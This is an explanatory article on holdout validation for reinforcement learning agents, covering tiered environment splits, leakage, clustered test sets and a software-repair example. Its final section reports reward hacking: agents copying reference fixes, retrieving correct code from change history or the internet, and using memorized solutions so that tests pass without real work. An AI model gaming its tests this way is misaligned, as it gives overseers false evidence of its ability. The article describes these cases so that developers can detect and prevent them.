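# Multi-level holdout validation in reinforcement learning

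## The four tiers and why reinforcement learning needs them

Multi-level holdout validation is a procedure for deciding whether a program trained by reinforcement learning is fit for real use. Developers divide the program's environments into four tiers. They train it in the training environments, tune it and choose between versions in the validation environments, and run the chosen version once through the test environments. The fourth tier is live use, where the program does real work under monitoring that can stop it. Researchers in supervised learning, which trains programs on fixed sets of labelled examples, have held back data in a similar way for decades. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the practice late, and parts of it are poorly suited to their field.

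### Basic terms

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting in an *environment* and collecting rewards. The environment might be a game level, a plant simulator, or a software repository with a bug to fix. At each step, it takes in an action and returns an observation and a reward, a number measuring progress on the task. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the action. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write policies as programs, defines a policy as a function of the current observation and whatever the policy has retained from earlier interaction. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same inputs, while a stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution. An *episode* is one complete run, from reset to finish.

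The *return* is the reward added up over an episode. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below one, so that a quick success is worth more than a slow one:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maze where the only reward is a 1 at the goal. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps has a return of roughly 0.84 to 0.86.

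A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of an environment, a training run or a tuning run. With a different seed, the game generates another level, or the neural network starts from other weights. Patterson and colleagues attribute the differences between agents trained by the same algorithm to how each agent starts out and what data it happens to meet. These differences can be large. In an earlier draft, Patterson and colleagues give the example of DQN, a widely used algorithm, on Mountain Car, a standard control problem. Agents needed about 425 steps on average to reach the goal, but a randomly chosen agent most likely needed about 500, and some needed only 250. Patterson and colleagues judge that five training runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even thirty can be too few when results are heavily skewed.

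*Hyperparameters* are settings fixed before training starts, such as the size of each learning step or the number of layers in the network. They matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied between 7 and 11 of them per algorithm across a range of standard tasks. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 settings. Hyperparameters therefore have to be chosen carefully, and validation needs a tier for choosing them.

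### The three-way split in supervised learning

Supervised learning has a standard answer to where that place should be. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a developer wants to fit a function to some data and has to choose a penalty on overly complicated fits from 0, 0.1 and 0.5. She divides the data into training, validation and test sets, fits the function on the training set once with each penalty, and compares the results on the validation set. If 0.1 gives the best result, she fits the function again with that penalty on the training and validation data together, then measures its accuracy on the test set, which she hasn't used until then.

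Each set guards against a different way of being fooled. A flexible model can memorise its training examples, noise included, so its training score says little about new cases. This is overfitting, and the validation set exposes it. But the winning penalty won on particular validation examples, partly by luck, and its validation score is therefore a little too good as well. Only the test set gives an estimate that neither the fitting nor the choosing has touched. (Some writers swap the names and call the final set the validation set. The roles stay the same.)

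*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the principles behind this practice to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten character recognition, whose dataset he shared with other researchers by mail. DARPA, the American defence research agency, later had the money and authority to make shared data and common scoring the norm in artificial intelligence research. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the arrangement as a rule that researchers may use the training set however they like and rank models on the test set.

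Competitions on the website Kaggle show why one held-out set may not be enough. In the more than one hundred competitions that Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied, entrants could repeatedly check their progress against a holdout set used for a public ranking. A separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The public holdout set served roughly as a validation set, and the organisers evidently did not want to award prizes based on it.

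### What changes when the agent makes its own data

A reinforcement learning agent produces its training data by acting, whereas a supervised dataset exists before training begins. The quality of the agent's data therefore depends on what it has learned so far. Patterson and colleagues argue that, as a result, many standard tools, including test-set splits and cross-validation for choosing between models, either work differently in reinforcement learning or have no counterpart there. They put this more bluntly in an earlier draft, writing that the split had "no clear analog."

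Their argument depends on what one wants to evaluate. They mainly have in mind *online* learning, where the agent keeps learning while it is in use. The researcher is then evaluating the learning algorithm, whose performance can be seen only while it runs, and there is no separate training phase from which to hold anything back. They compare the researcher to a scientist watching rats learn a maze. The comparison is fair, because a scientist who wants to know how fast a rat learns a maze should time it in that maze.

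Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the most common benchmarks still used the same environments for training and testing, which offers little insight into how well a trained policy will perform in a new environment. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The game generates each level from a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, then tested all nine on unseen levels with no further learning.

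The training and test levels came from the same distribution, so any gap between the two scores was overfitting. The gap was substantial for agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Scoring agents only on their training levels would not have revealed it.

The old custom of testing agents on their training levels may also have discouraged researchers from using methods that reduce overfitting. Standard methods in supervised learning include L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Researchers seldom used such methods in deep reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues suspect this was because the methods seemed to bring no benefit when the training and test sets were the same. With separate test levels, both L2 regularisation and dropout reduced the gap between training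 and test performance.

The solution is to split environments instead of data points. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) draws this analogy with supervised learning, training the agent on one set of starting situations and scoring it on a separate set, where it does not learn. *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control* (2022) adopts the supervised terms "training", "validation" and "test", and uses the test score as a proxy for the system's score in production.

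Patterson and colleagues sketch a way to apply holdout validation when a developer has collected several environments from a larger class. Each environment works like a training example, but the learner is the procedure that picks hyperparameters. The developer lets that procedure see some of the environments, then tests the hyperparameters it proposes in the others. If there are few environments, the developer can leave out each one in turn and average the results, as in cross-validation. Patterson and colleagues know of nobody who has used this leave-one-out version, and they warn that it might have biases of its own. They also find no sensible way for an online agent to routinely use cross-validation to choose its own hyperparameters.

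They also raise a serious practical objection. An engineer who has to control one physical system does not usually have a collection of similar systems to practise on. For something like data-centre cooling, trying even a handful of hyperparameter settings on the real installation may be unrealistic.

So the split still works in reinforcement learning under two conditions. First, the policy must stop learning before its evaluation, because a policy that keeps changing in live use soon differs from the one that passed. Second, the developers need a population of environments to divide. Game levels and software repositories easily provide one. For a single power plant, developers can use variations on a simulator, but these meet the condition only to the extent that they resemble the plant.

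### What each tier is for

Under the protocol, the tiers differ in what developers may do with them and in who gets to see the results.

| Tier | Permitted use | How often | Who may see results | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Updating the policy from its rewards | Without limit | The learning algorithm and the developers, in full detail | How to change the policy |
| Validation | Comparing hyperparameters, checkpoints and candidates, with no training | Repeatedly | The developers | Which single policy to put forward |
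| Test | The release test | Once per release decision | The people who decide on release | Whether the candidate may go into use |
| Live | Real work under monitoring | Continuously | The operators and the automatic monitors | Whether to widen, hold or stop its use |

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved during training. The *candidate policy* is the one version that enters the release test, and the *incumbent policy* is the policy or simple rule now in use. The incumbent sets the standard the candidate has to meet and is the fallback if the candidate fails in live use. Developers can use the test tier only once because any result they see can influence what they build next.

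The column on who may see results is the easiest to neglect. EvoPolicyGym has unusually strict visibility rules. For each environment, a coding agent gets 128 training episodes with full records. When that budget runs out, the server picks the checkpoint with the best average on 16 validation cases and scores it on 32 held-out cases. The agent never sees either set of cases or its results on them, so it cannot tailor its revisions to them. The benchmark is more a precedent for the visibility rules than for the training, because its policies are programs that a language model writes and its splits are by starting case.

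Human developers usually look at validation scores every day and adjust accordingly. The validation tier exists for this purpose, but these adjustments mean it cannot also serve as the test tier. Current work on code agents often has only two roles, training and evaluation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, assigns one set of environments to early practice with shell commands and another to the main training, and reserves SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, for evaluation. It calls the separation of training and evaluation "non-negotiable". However, its table of roles has no validation set, and a team that picked checkpoints by their SWE-bench scores would be tuning on the benchmark reserved for evaluation.

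Live use requires a fourth tier because even good test environments come from the developers' collection. Users bring cases that nobody thought to collect, and their needs change over time.

### Where the protocol comes from

The protocol has no known founding paper. It combines parts of several traditions, most of which developed largely separately from reinforcement learning.

The separation of training, validation and test data comes from supervised learning. The release test comes from research on safe policy improvement, where it is known as a safety test. A new policy replaces the old one only if data kept apart from training give high confidence that it is good enough. The rules for checking a growing stream of results many times without raising too many false alarms come from sequential statistics, which grew out of problems such as industrial inspection. Two more tools come from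 software operations: the *canary release*, in which a new version first handles a small share of the traffic, and the *circuit breaker*, which stops the policy when a preset condition is met and switches to a fallback. Newer statistical work, including Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), studies how analysts can reuse the same held-out data without making them unreliable.

Some researchers have already combined two or more of these parts. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Zolfagharian (2024) pairs a method for testing deep reinforcement learning agents before deployment with one that monitors their safety at run time, and presents the two as complementary.

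### A running example: the software-repair agent

Consider a company that wants to deploy an agent to fix bugs. The company and all its numbers are invented.

Each task consists of a software repository and a description of something wrong with it, which together form one environment. The agent observes file contents and command output, and acts by running commands and editing code. An episode is one attempt at one task, and it succeeds if the repository's tests pass at the end. The policy is a language model whose weights the company adjusts in training and then freezes.

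The company has collected 1,000 tasks from 40 repositories, 25 from each. It divides them by whole repositories, so that no codebase appears in two tiers:

| Tier | Repositories | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 28 | 700 |
| Validation | 6 | 150 |
| Test | 6 | 150 |

Dividing by repository is stricter than some current practice. *EnvHarness* (2026), for example, divides by issue. It takes 100 training tasks from the Lite subset of SWE-bench and evaluates on 407 issues from the Verified subset that are not in Lite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a strict split by environment as well as by task.

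The company already has a repair agent in service that solves 55% of tasks, and it must compare any candidate with this incumbent. Whichever agent is deployed receives 5,000 tickets a day, each a real customer bug report.

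## How to divide environments between tiers

The software-repair company divided its tasks by repository. Assigning all 1,000 tasks to tiers at random would have been easier and would have given every tier a similar mix. The better method depends on what the agent will encounter in use. If the tickets come from customers' own repositories, nearly every codebase will be new to the agent, and a test on codebases it trained in would overstate how well it will do.

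The general rule is to hold out whatever will be new in deployment. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, argue for this rule with medical data. One of their examples is the EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain, which researchers cut into short stretches called epochs. If epochs from one person are in both the training set and the test set, both sets contain signals peculiar to that person. The score then measures performance on new recordings of known people, while a clinic usually wants to know about performance on new patients. Repeating the random split many times makes the score more stable, but it still doesn't measure performance on new patients.

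The rule also excludes splits that are too strict. If the repair agent will only work on the company's own 40 repositories, holding out 12 of them would keep useful code out of training and measure a skill the company doesn't need. The company should hold out recent issues from all 40 instead.

The table lists the usual units, roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

| Unit held out | What is new at test time | Claim about future use that a good score supports |
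|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Noise, starting positions and whatever else the seed controls | The policy copes with fresh runs of the same setting |
| Generated levels | The layout | The policy copes with new levels from the same generator |
| Parameter ranges | Physical properties, size or difficulty | The policy copes with settings between or beyond those it trained on |
| Time periods | Conditions after a cut-off date | The policy would have coped with the period that followed |
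| Families of tasks | The kind of task | The policy has a skill that carries over to other kinds of task |

The order is only rough. A time split is mild if little changes after the cut-off and very demanding if a lot does.

### Random seeds

A seed split is the easiest to set up, since the developers only have to reserve some seed numbers. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026) gives a careful current example. It presents a method for training teams of cooperating agents and tests it in three simulated domains, including wildfire fighting on a small grid. The environment seed selects the world an episode runs in, including its layout, where fires start and the noise in the agents' observations.

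The experiments use three separate pools of seeds. Training starts at seed 301 and uses a new seed for each of 12 parallel runs in each of 1,000 episodes, so every method trains in the same 12,000 or so worlds. Tuning uses validation seeds from 100 upwards. All the reported scores come from seeds 201 to 300. Every method faces the same 100 test worlds, so comparing scores world by world cancels out differences in difficulty.

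The validation pool has a stated first number but no stated last number. Validation runs during training use 30 or 50 episodes, well short of the test worlds, but a run of more than 101 episodes would reach them. Anyone copying the scheme should write down the first and last numbers of each pool.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained one policy per method, all with the same random training seed, and they state that their comparisons depend on that seed. This would be acceptable for a release decision, because a company deploys one particular policy and wants to know about that one. It is a weaker basis for claims about a training method, because agents trained with the same algorithm can differ substantially.

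How strict a seed split is depends on what the seed controls. In the wildfire domain, each new seed produces a new layout, so splitting by seed is nearly as strict as splitting by generated level. In a simulator where the seed only changes the starting position, a policy could memorise the layout and still pass.

### Generated levels

Researchers worried about this kind of overfitting before deep reinforcement learning. In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argued in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that the field was particularly vulnerable to "environment overfitting", where agents get misleadingly high scores because they suit the evaluation environments. They proposed evaluating on several environments sampled from a distribution. In a companion paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, they pointed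 out that many published results came from a very small set of environments and often reported the best parameters found by ad hoc tuning. They called for problem generators with explicit parameters for the variations a learner should withstand.

That criticism was mainly about researchers fitting their methods to a benchmark. By 2018, several groups had shown that trained policies also memorise. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes agents that were trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game and scored close to the maximum on it, but often did worse on other levels than a policy that picks actions at random. Training on four human-designed levels improved test scores only marginally. Cobbe and colleagues note that in this work, agents' performance on human-designed levels also depended strongly on which generator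 had made their training levels. So results on unseen levels from one generator don't support claims beyond that generator, such as how well agents would do on levels designed by people.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in generated mazes where agents that all earned the best possible reward in training could have drastically different test performance. It also reports that common ways of adding randomness, such as starting each episode from a random position, do not necessarily prevent or even detect overfitting.

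The CoinRun experiments found a substantial gap between training and test performance when agents had fewer than 4,000 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million steps, averaged each score over 10,000 episodes, and ran the experiment five times with fresh training levels. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million distinct ones and did best on the test levels.

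They found overfitting in two other games. One was a harder version of CoinRun with larger levels and several coins, where the gap persisted up to about 4,000 levels even though each agent trained for two billion steps. Past a certain point, scores on the training levels also rose as the number of levels grew, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum and helps agents learn skills that are useful across levels.

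When they replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones during training, performance on unseen levels improved more than with any of the standard regularisation methods they had tried. This is compatible with the maze study, despite the apparent conflict, because randomness can reduce overfitting in one game but not in another. Developers need unseen levels to find out whether it has worked in theirs.

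Four thousand levels is not a general threshold either. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that deep reinforcement learning generalises well once the simulated training data are diverse enough, but that overfitting is more prominent when agents observe natural images.

All these experiments trained networks from scratch on games, mazes or control problems. A software-repair agent starts from a language model already trained on a lot of code, so CoinRun's numbers can't be used to estimate how many repositories it needs. The recent work on language-model agents described in the previous section doesn't isolate the effect of moving to an unfamiliar environment, because EvoPolicyGym holds out starting cases and EnvHarness holds out issues. For now, a company that wants to know the size of this effect for its own agent has to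 compare the agent's scores on new tasks from the training repositories with its scores on repositories it has never seen.

### Parameter ranges

In control problems, environments often differ in physical properties rather than layout. *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization* (Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues, 2020) used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers varied five properties, including the pole's length and the cart's weight, and trained agents on either 10 or 100 combinations. They then chose between models on 100 other combinations and reported scores on a further 100.

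This is a proper three-way split, and the results show why a developer might want one. In the version where the properties stay fixed during an episode, the average score of Kamienny and colleagues' method rose from 77 to 90 when the number of training combinations increased from 10 to 100, while a plain recurrent network's went from 81 to 80. The comparison is rough because each average comes from only three training runs, with large spreads at 10 combinations, but it suggests that more training environments help some methods more than others. Kamienny and colleagues also saw scores decline after about four million training steps, which they thought might be due to overfitting to the training tasks. A validation tier lets developers notice such a decline and keep an earlier checkpoint.

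Their training and test values appear to come from the same range, so the test mostly measures *interpolation*, or coping with values that lie between familiar ones. To test *extrapolation*, or coping with values outside the training range, the developers have to hold out part of the range. In a 2018 benchmark described by Cobbe and colleagues, Packer and colleagues modified six classic environments so that they could train and test agents on different parameter ranges and measure both abilities.

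Two experiments that tested agents on larger mazes than they had trained on had very different results. In *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent trained on 100 mazes of between 5×5 and 13×13 cells. It was then tested on 900 mazes, the largest of which were 21×21 and had roughly three times the navigable space of the largest training mazes. Even in these, the agent found more than 90% of its targets within the 4,500-step limit. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), an agent trained on many variations of 2×2 mazes performed considerably worse in 3×3 ones.

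The map-reading agent had a map of each maze and had trained on five sizes, which probably explains much of the difference. Training on only one size doesn't require an agent to learn anything that holds across sizes. Developers who expect larger or harder cases in deployment should therefore vary size in training and keep the largest cases for the test tier.

### Time periods

Some environments change over time, and the cases new to the agent are the future ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving*, Avanzi, Richman and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to estimate how much an insurer still owes on each open claim. Each claim is an episode, and the agent revises its estimate as payments come in.

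A random split by claim would put future information into the training set, because some training claims would settle after the date of the insurer's estimate. The agent would learn their final cost and, through it, perhaps the effect of inflation after that date. In their main simulations, Avanzi and colleagues instead split the data at the end of quarter 40. If an accident happens in quarter 35 and the claim settles in quarter 50, the claim's data up to the end of quarter 40 go into the training set and the rest into the test set.

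The same claim therefore appears in both tiers. This is correct here, though it would be leakage under a rule that no claim may cross the boundary. On the day of the estimate, a real insurer has thousands of open claims and knows their history but not their future.

Validation data must also come later in time than the training data. Avanzi and colleagues divide the first 40 quarters into three equal intervals. They train the agent on the first and score it on claims that settle in the second, then train it on the first two and score it on claims that settle in the third. They average the results for each hyperparameter setting and choose the setting with the best average. More intervals would give more results to average, but fewer claims would settle in each. The earliest intervals may also be out of date. For example, in their most complex simulations, the pattern of claims changes abruptly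 at quarter 20.

A time split tests a model on only one stretch of history, no matter how many insurance claims it contains. Avanzi and colleagues could average over 30 simulated datasets at each level of complexity, but a real insurer has only one history. If the test period happened to be calm, a good score is little evidence of how the model would perform in a crisis.

### Families of tasks

The strictest split holds out a whole kind of task, and *The Animal-AI Environment* explains why. Suppose researchers use mazes to test whether an agent can navigate. If the agent has trained on similar mazes, they can't tell whether a good score reflects an ability to navigate or just familiarity with such mazes. They should therefore keep the types of maze they plan to use for testing out of training.

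For the repair agent, a family might be a programming language, so the company could train on Python and JavaScript and test on Rust. It should do this if it plans to accept tickets in languages it has no training tasks for, and otherwise it probably shouldn't. A poor score would be hard to interpret, since it might mean that the agent had learned nothing general or only that Rust is very different. There are also few languages to hold out, which would make an estimate for new languages very uncertain. Baygin and colleagues warn of the same problem in studies with only a few medical centres.

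### When the agent has only one environment

Developers of a controller that will only ever run one cooling plant may reasonably ask why they should hold out environments when fresh seeds would be enough. Much of the field has relied on seeds in this way. Avanzi and colleagues describe the usual tuning method as training agents with different settings on different seeds and keeping the setting with the best average.

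If the environment really is fixed, the developers are right, and the rule agrees with them. An agent that has memorised the way through a maze that never changes has solved that maze. Only the noise is new from one run to the next, so seeds are the correct unit. (The developers still need separate seeds for tuning and for the final score, since settings can overfit to tuning seeds too.)

Few real installations stay fixed for long, however. Pumps wear out, filters clog and summers get hotter. A policy for such a plant will face conditions it was not trained on, so the developers should hold out a later period if they have records to replay or a simulator that can imitate ageing. Testing the policy with new noise alone would not reveal that it depends on this year's conditions.

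Many developers also train in a simulator because mistakes in the real plant are expensive. In that case, the plant is the new environment. The simulator's values for friction, delays and heat loss are partly guesses, and a policy may come to rely on one set of guesses. Testing on held-out parameter values catches some of this reliance, but it can't catch effects that the simulator leaves out. Only a cautious start in live use is likely to reveal those.

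So the objection applies to a fixed environment in which the agent can train directly, but not to claims about the training method. A claim that the same method will work at the next plant needs evidence from several plants, as Whiteson and colleagues argued in 2011.

### Leakage between tiers

Even with the right unit, information can pass from one tier to another. The repair company has at least three routes to worry about.

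Shared code is the most obvious link between repositories. Two repositories with different names may contain the same library, or one may have started as a copy of the other. If one is in the training tier and the other is in the test tier, the agent may already have practised on the file it has to fix. The company should look for shared files before it splits anything, and keep related repositories in the same tier. This may leave it with fewer than 40 independent groups.

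Near-duplicate tasks can also end up in different tiers. Developers often apply one fix to several versions of a product, and teams that generate tasks automatically may produce hundreds from one template. Dividing by repository keeps duplicates within a repository in the same tier, but not tasks built from a template used across many repositories, so the company should also compare task descriptions and fixes between tiers. Exact matching is not enough, because renaming a variable would defeat it.

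Leakage through pretraining data is the hardest to deal with. The language model behind the agent may have been pretrained on public test repositories and their fixes, and no later division of tasks can undo this. Private repositories are safer, as are bugs fixed after the model's training cutoff. Using such bugs adds a time split to the split by repository. But when the company moves to a newer model with more recent training data, that data may include these bugs.

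Such contamination affects a comparison with the incumbent less if both agents use the same underlying model, because both have had the same prior exposure. If only the candidate has a newer model, the comparison may be misleading, since the newer model's advantage could come partly from memorization.

Preparing the data can also leak information from the test set. Baygin and colleagues give the example of normalisation, which rescales measurements using their average and spread. If analysts compute these figures on the whole dataset before splitting it, the test set influences training. The same applies to any step that learns from data. In reinforcement learning, developers often rescale observations or rewards, and they should compute the scaling in the training environments and then freeze it. Cobbe and colleagues did something similar with batch normalisation, which rescales signals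 inside the network, by using a moving average of training statistics in their test runs.

If a company discards every test task that its current agents fail because it suspects those tasks are broken, the score will rise even though the agents haven't improved. Whoever checks for broken tasks has to do so without looking at which agents solved them.

### How much a clustered test set is worth

Dividing by repository makes the company's 150 test results less informative than 150 results from unrelated repositories. The test tasks come from only six repositories, and tasks in one repository tend to be easy or hard together. If the agent can't get a project's unusual build system to work, it may fail all 25 of that project's tasks.

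Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. Suppose there are n tasks in groups of m. Let each result have variance σ², and let any two results from the same group have correlation ρ. For unrelated tasks, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. But each task also has m − 1 companions in its group, and each of them adds a covariance of ρσ². The variance of the average becomes:

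variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of tasks by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated tasks that would give an equally precise average. With 25 tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.1:

design effect = 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4

effective sample size = 150 / 3.4 ≈ 44

For an agent that solves 55% of tasks overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that solve rates differ between repositories with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which is quite plausible for software projects. This correlation raises the standard error of the overall solve rate from 4.1 points to 7.5. A company that ignored the clustering would be far too confident in its result, so the confidence bound in the release test has to account for clustering.

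Collecting more tasks from the same repositories barely helps, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.1.

| Test set | Tasks | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 repositories, 25 tasks each | 150 | 3.4 | 44 |
| 6 repositories, 50 tasks each | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |
| 30 repositories, 5 tasks each | 150 | 1.4 | 107 |
| 150 repositories, 1 task each | 150 | 1.0 | 150 |

With six repositories, the effective sample size cannot exceed 60, however many tasks the company writes. Collecting five tasks from each of 30 repositories would be much better, although setting up a new repository so that an agent can run its tests usually takes more work than adding a task to an existing one.

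Baygin and colleagues count more cautiously, treating 600 EEG epochs from 30 people as 30 independent units when the claim is about new people. The formula gives the same count if the correlation between epochs from the same person is 1, so that further epochs from that person add no information. By that count, the company's test tier has six units.

The correlation for software tasks is probably somewhere in between. At 0.02, the company's 150 tasks would give about as much information as 101 independent tasks, and at 0.3 only about as much as 18. The company can estimate the correlation from how much solve rates vary between repositories, but with only six validation repositories the estimate will be rough. Running the incumbent on the same test tasks may help, because a repository that is hard for one agent is often hard for the other, so some of the variation cancels when their solve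 rates are subtracted.

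## Scoring held-out environments when the reward can be gamed

Collecting more repositories makes the company's score more precise, but it doesn't make the score measure the right thing. In every tier, the company counts a task as solved if the repository's tests pass. This is a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the working software the company wants. An agent can also earn the reward by getting the tests to pass without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*.

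*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead. Testing the arm with other blocks in other positions would not have exposed the problem, because flipping earns the reward in those tests too.

### The same flaw in every tier

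Suppose an early version of the repair agent learns to find and copy the reference solution, the fix the repository's own developers made. The tests pass because the copied code is correct. But a customer's ticket has no reference solution, so this skill won't help in live use.

This version passes 70% of the training tasks and 66% of the validation tasks. The small gap suggests little overfitting, and 66% is well above the incumbent's 55%. The company then asks reviewers to read the record of each run and strike out every pass in which the agent copied the fix.

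| | Tests pass | Tests pass and the agent wrote the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 70% | 53% |
| Validation tasks | 66% | 50% |

Comparing the rows shows how well the agent performs on new repositories, and comparing the columns shows how much of its score comes from copying. The column comparison requires a second scoring method.

The 50% score may understate the agent's ability, since it may have copied some fixes that it could have worked out itself. The company can block the agent's access to reference solutions and rerun the 24 validation tasks in which it copied. If the agent then solves 6 of them, its score is 81 out of 150, or 54%. That is no better than the incumbent's score, assuming the same review doesn't invalidate any of the incumbent's passes.

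Real code-repair agents have gamed their reward. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training language-model agents by reinforcement learning. Its coding agent was trained on about 6,000 tasks from a dataset of working Python projects with bugs inserted, so a correct version of the code existed elsewhere. During training, agents sometimes retrieved that version from the project's change history or the internet instead of repairing the bug.

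He and colleagues responded by hiding the change history from the agent and blocking its network access except to a short list of approved services. They had found examples of the behaviour by recording training and validation runs and having AI agents check them for problems. They could not have found it from the test results alone, since a retrieved solution passes the tests.

*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found similar shortcuts in three openly available language models on two software benchmarks, including solutions memorized during training, which network restrictions can't block. Telling the agents to construct original solutions greatly reduced the shortcuts and had little effect on their ability to solve problems, which suggests that some of the copying was unnecessary. Still, the paper warns that instructions can't replace strict isolation. Further training on the same reward may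 also teach the agent to ignore the instruction.

### When the proxy and the true reward part

Reward hacking is one case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens when an agent trains on a proxy reward R₁ while its designers care about a true reward R₀. Both typically rise at first, but in some cases the true reward then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

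To see how often this happens, they generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. They computed policies under increasing *optimisation pressure*, from nearly random behaviour to the best possible policy for the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full pressure than at its peak. The law therefore holds often but far from always, although the rate for randomly generated rewards is weak evidence of the rate for tests that programmers write.

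Their explanation is geometric. When there are finitely many states and actions, one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less because of the discount factor. This list of numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*, η. The policy's expected return is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the rewards as the weights:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a)

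Each policy is then a point in a high-dimensional space, and all the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is an arrow in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in the arrow's direction. After removing any part of the arrows that can't affect the ranking of policies, the angle θ between the proxy reward's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how much the two rewards disagree. If θ is zero, they rank all policies the same way.

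Training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too at first. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary of the set of achievable policies and has to move along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

For example, in two dimensions, let both arrows have length one, with the proxy pointing 10° right of straight up and the true reward 20° left, so that they are 30° apart. At first, the policy moves along the proxy's arrow, and each unit of movement raises the true reward by 0.87. Then the policy reaches a flat ceiling and turns right. Each unit of movement now raises the proxy by 0.17 but lowers the true reward by 0.34.

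Karwowski and colleagues turn this picture into a rule for stopping training early. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops before the first step for which

[J₁(next policy) − J₁(current policy)] / distance between them < sin(θ) × length of R₁

Here J₁ is the return measured by the proxy, and the distance is between the two occupancy measures. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow raises the proxy at a rate of cos(φ) times the arrow's length. The true reward's arrow may be up to θ away from the proxy's, so the step could be at an angle of φ + θ to it. If that sum exceeds 90°, which happens exactly when cos(φ) is less than sin(θ), the step would lower at least one of the possible true rewards. In the example, sin(30°) is 0.5 and the slide along the ceiling gains only 0.17, so training stops at the ceiling.

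If the limit on the angle is correct, the rule prevents any fall in true reward, and it did so in every experiment. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking during training, the stopping point is the best point on the training path under the worst possible true reward.

Early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average in the experiments, depending on the type and size of the environment. If the true reward in the example had pointed 30° to the right of the proxy instead of the left, moving right along the ceiling would have gained 0.64 per unit, but the rule would still have stopped training because it has to allow for both cases. If the developers set the limit too high, training stops earlier than necessary, but if they set it too low, the agent may in the worst case do as badly as with no rule.

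The repair company can't apply the formula directly. Its agent's states include every possible condition of a codebase, and estimating an occupancy measure from sampled runs would be expensive and noisy. The angle between the test reward and the true reward would also be hard to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using a costly judgement of the true reward, such as expert opinion. But if the company collects those judgements before the agent has learned to copy, the test results may match them almost perfectly on the runs it has seen.

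The company can still use the general idea by scoring saved checkpoints with a measure closer to the true reward and looking for a peak in those scores, but this requires a second scorer.

### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

A peak in the true reward is harder to find if the fall after it is sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards, mainly varying the size of the neural network. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour.

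In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was to minimise commuting times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the cars behind them. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road, which left their own passengers stuck but kept the motorway cars, which were more numerous, moving fast. Average speed and average commuting time both rose.

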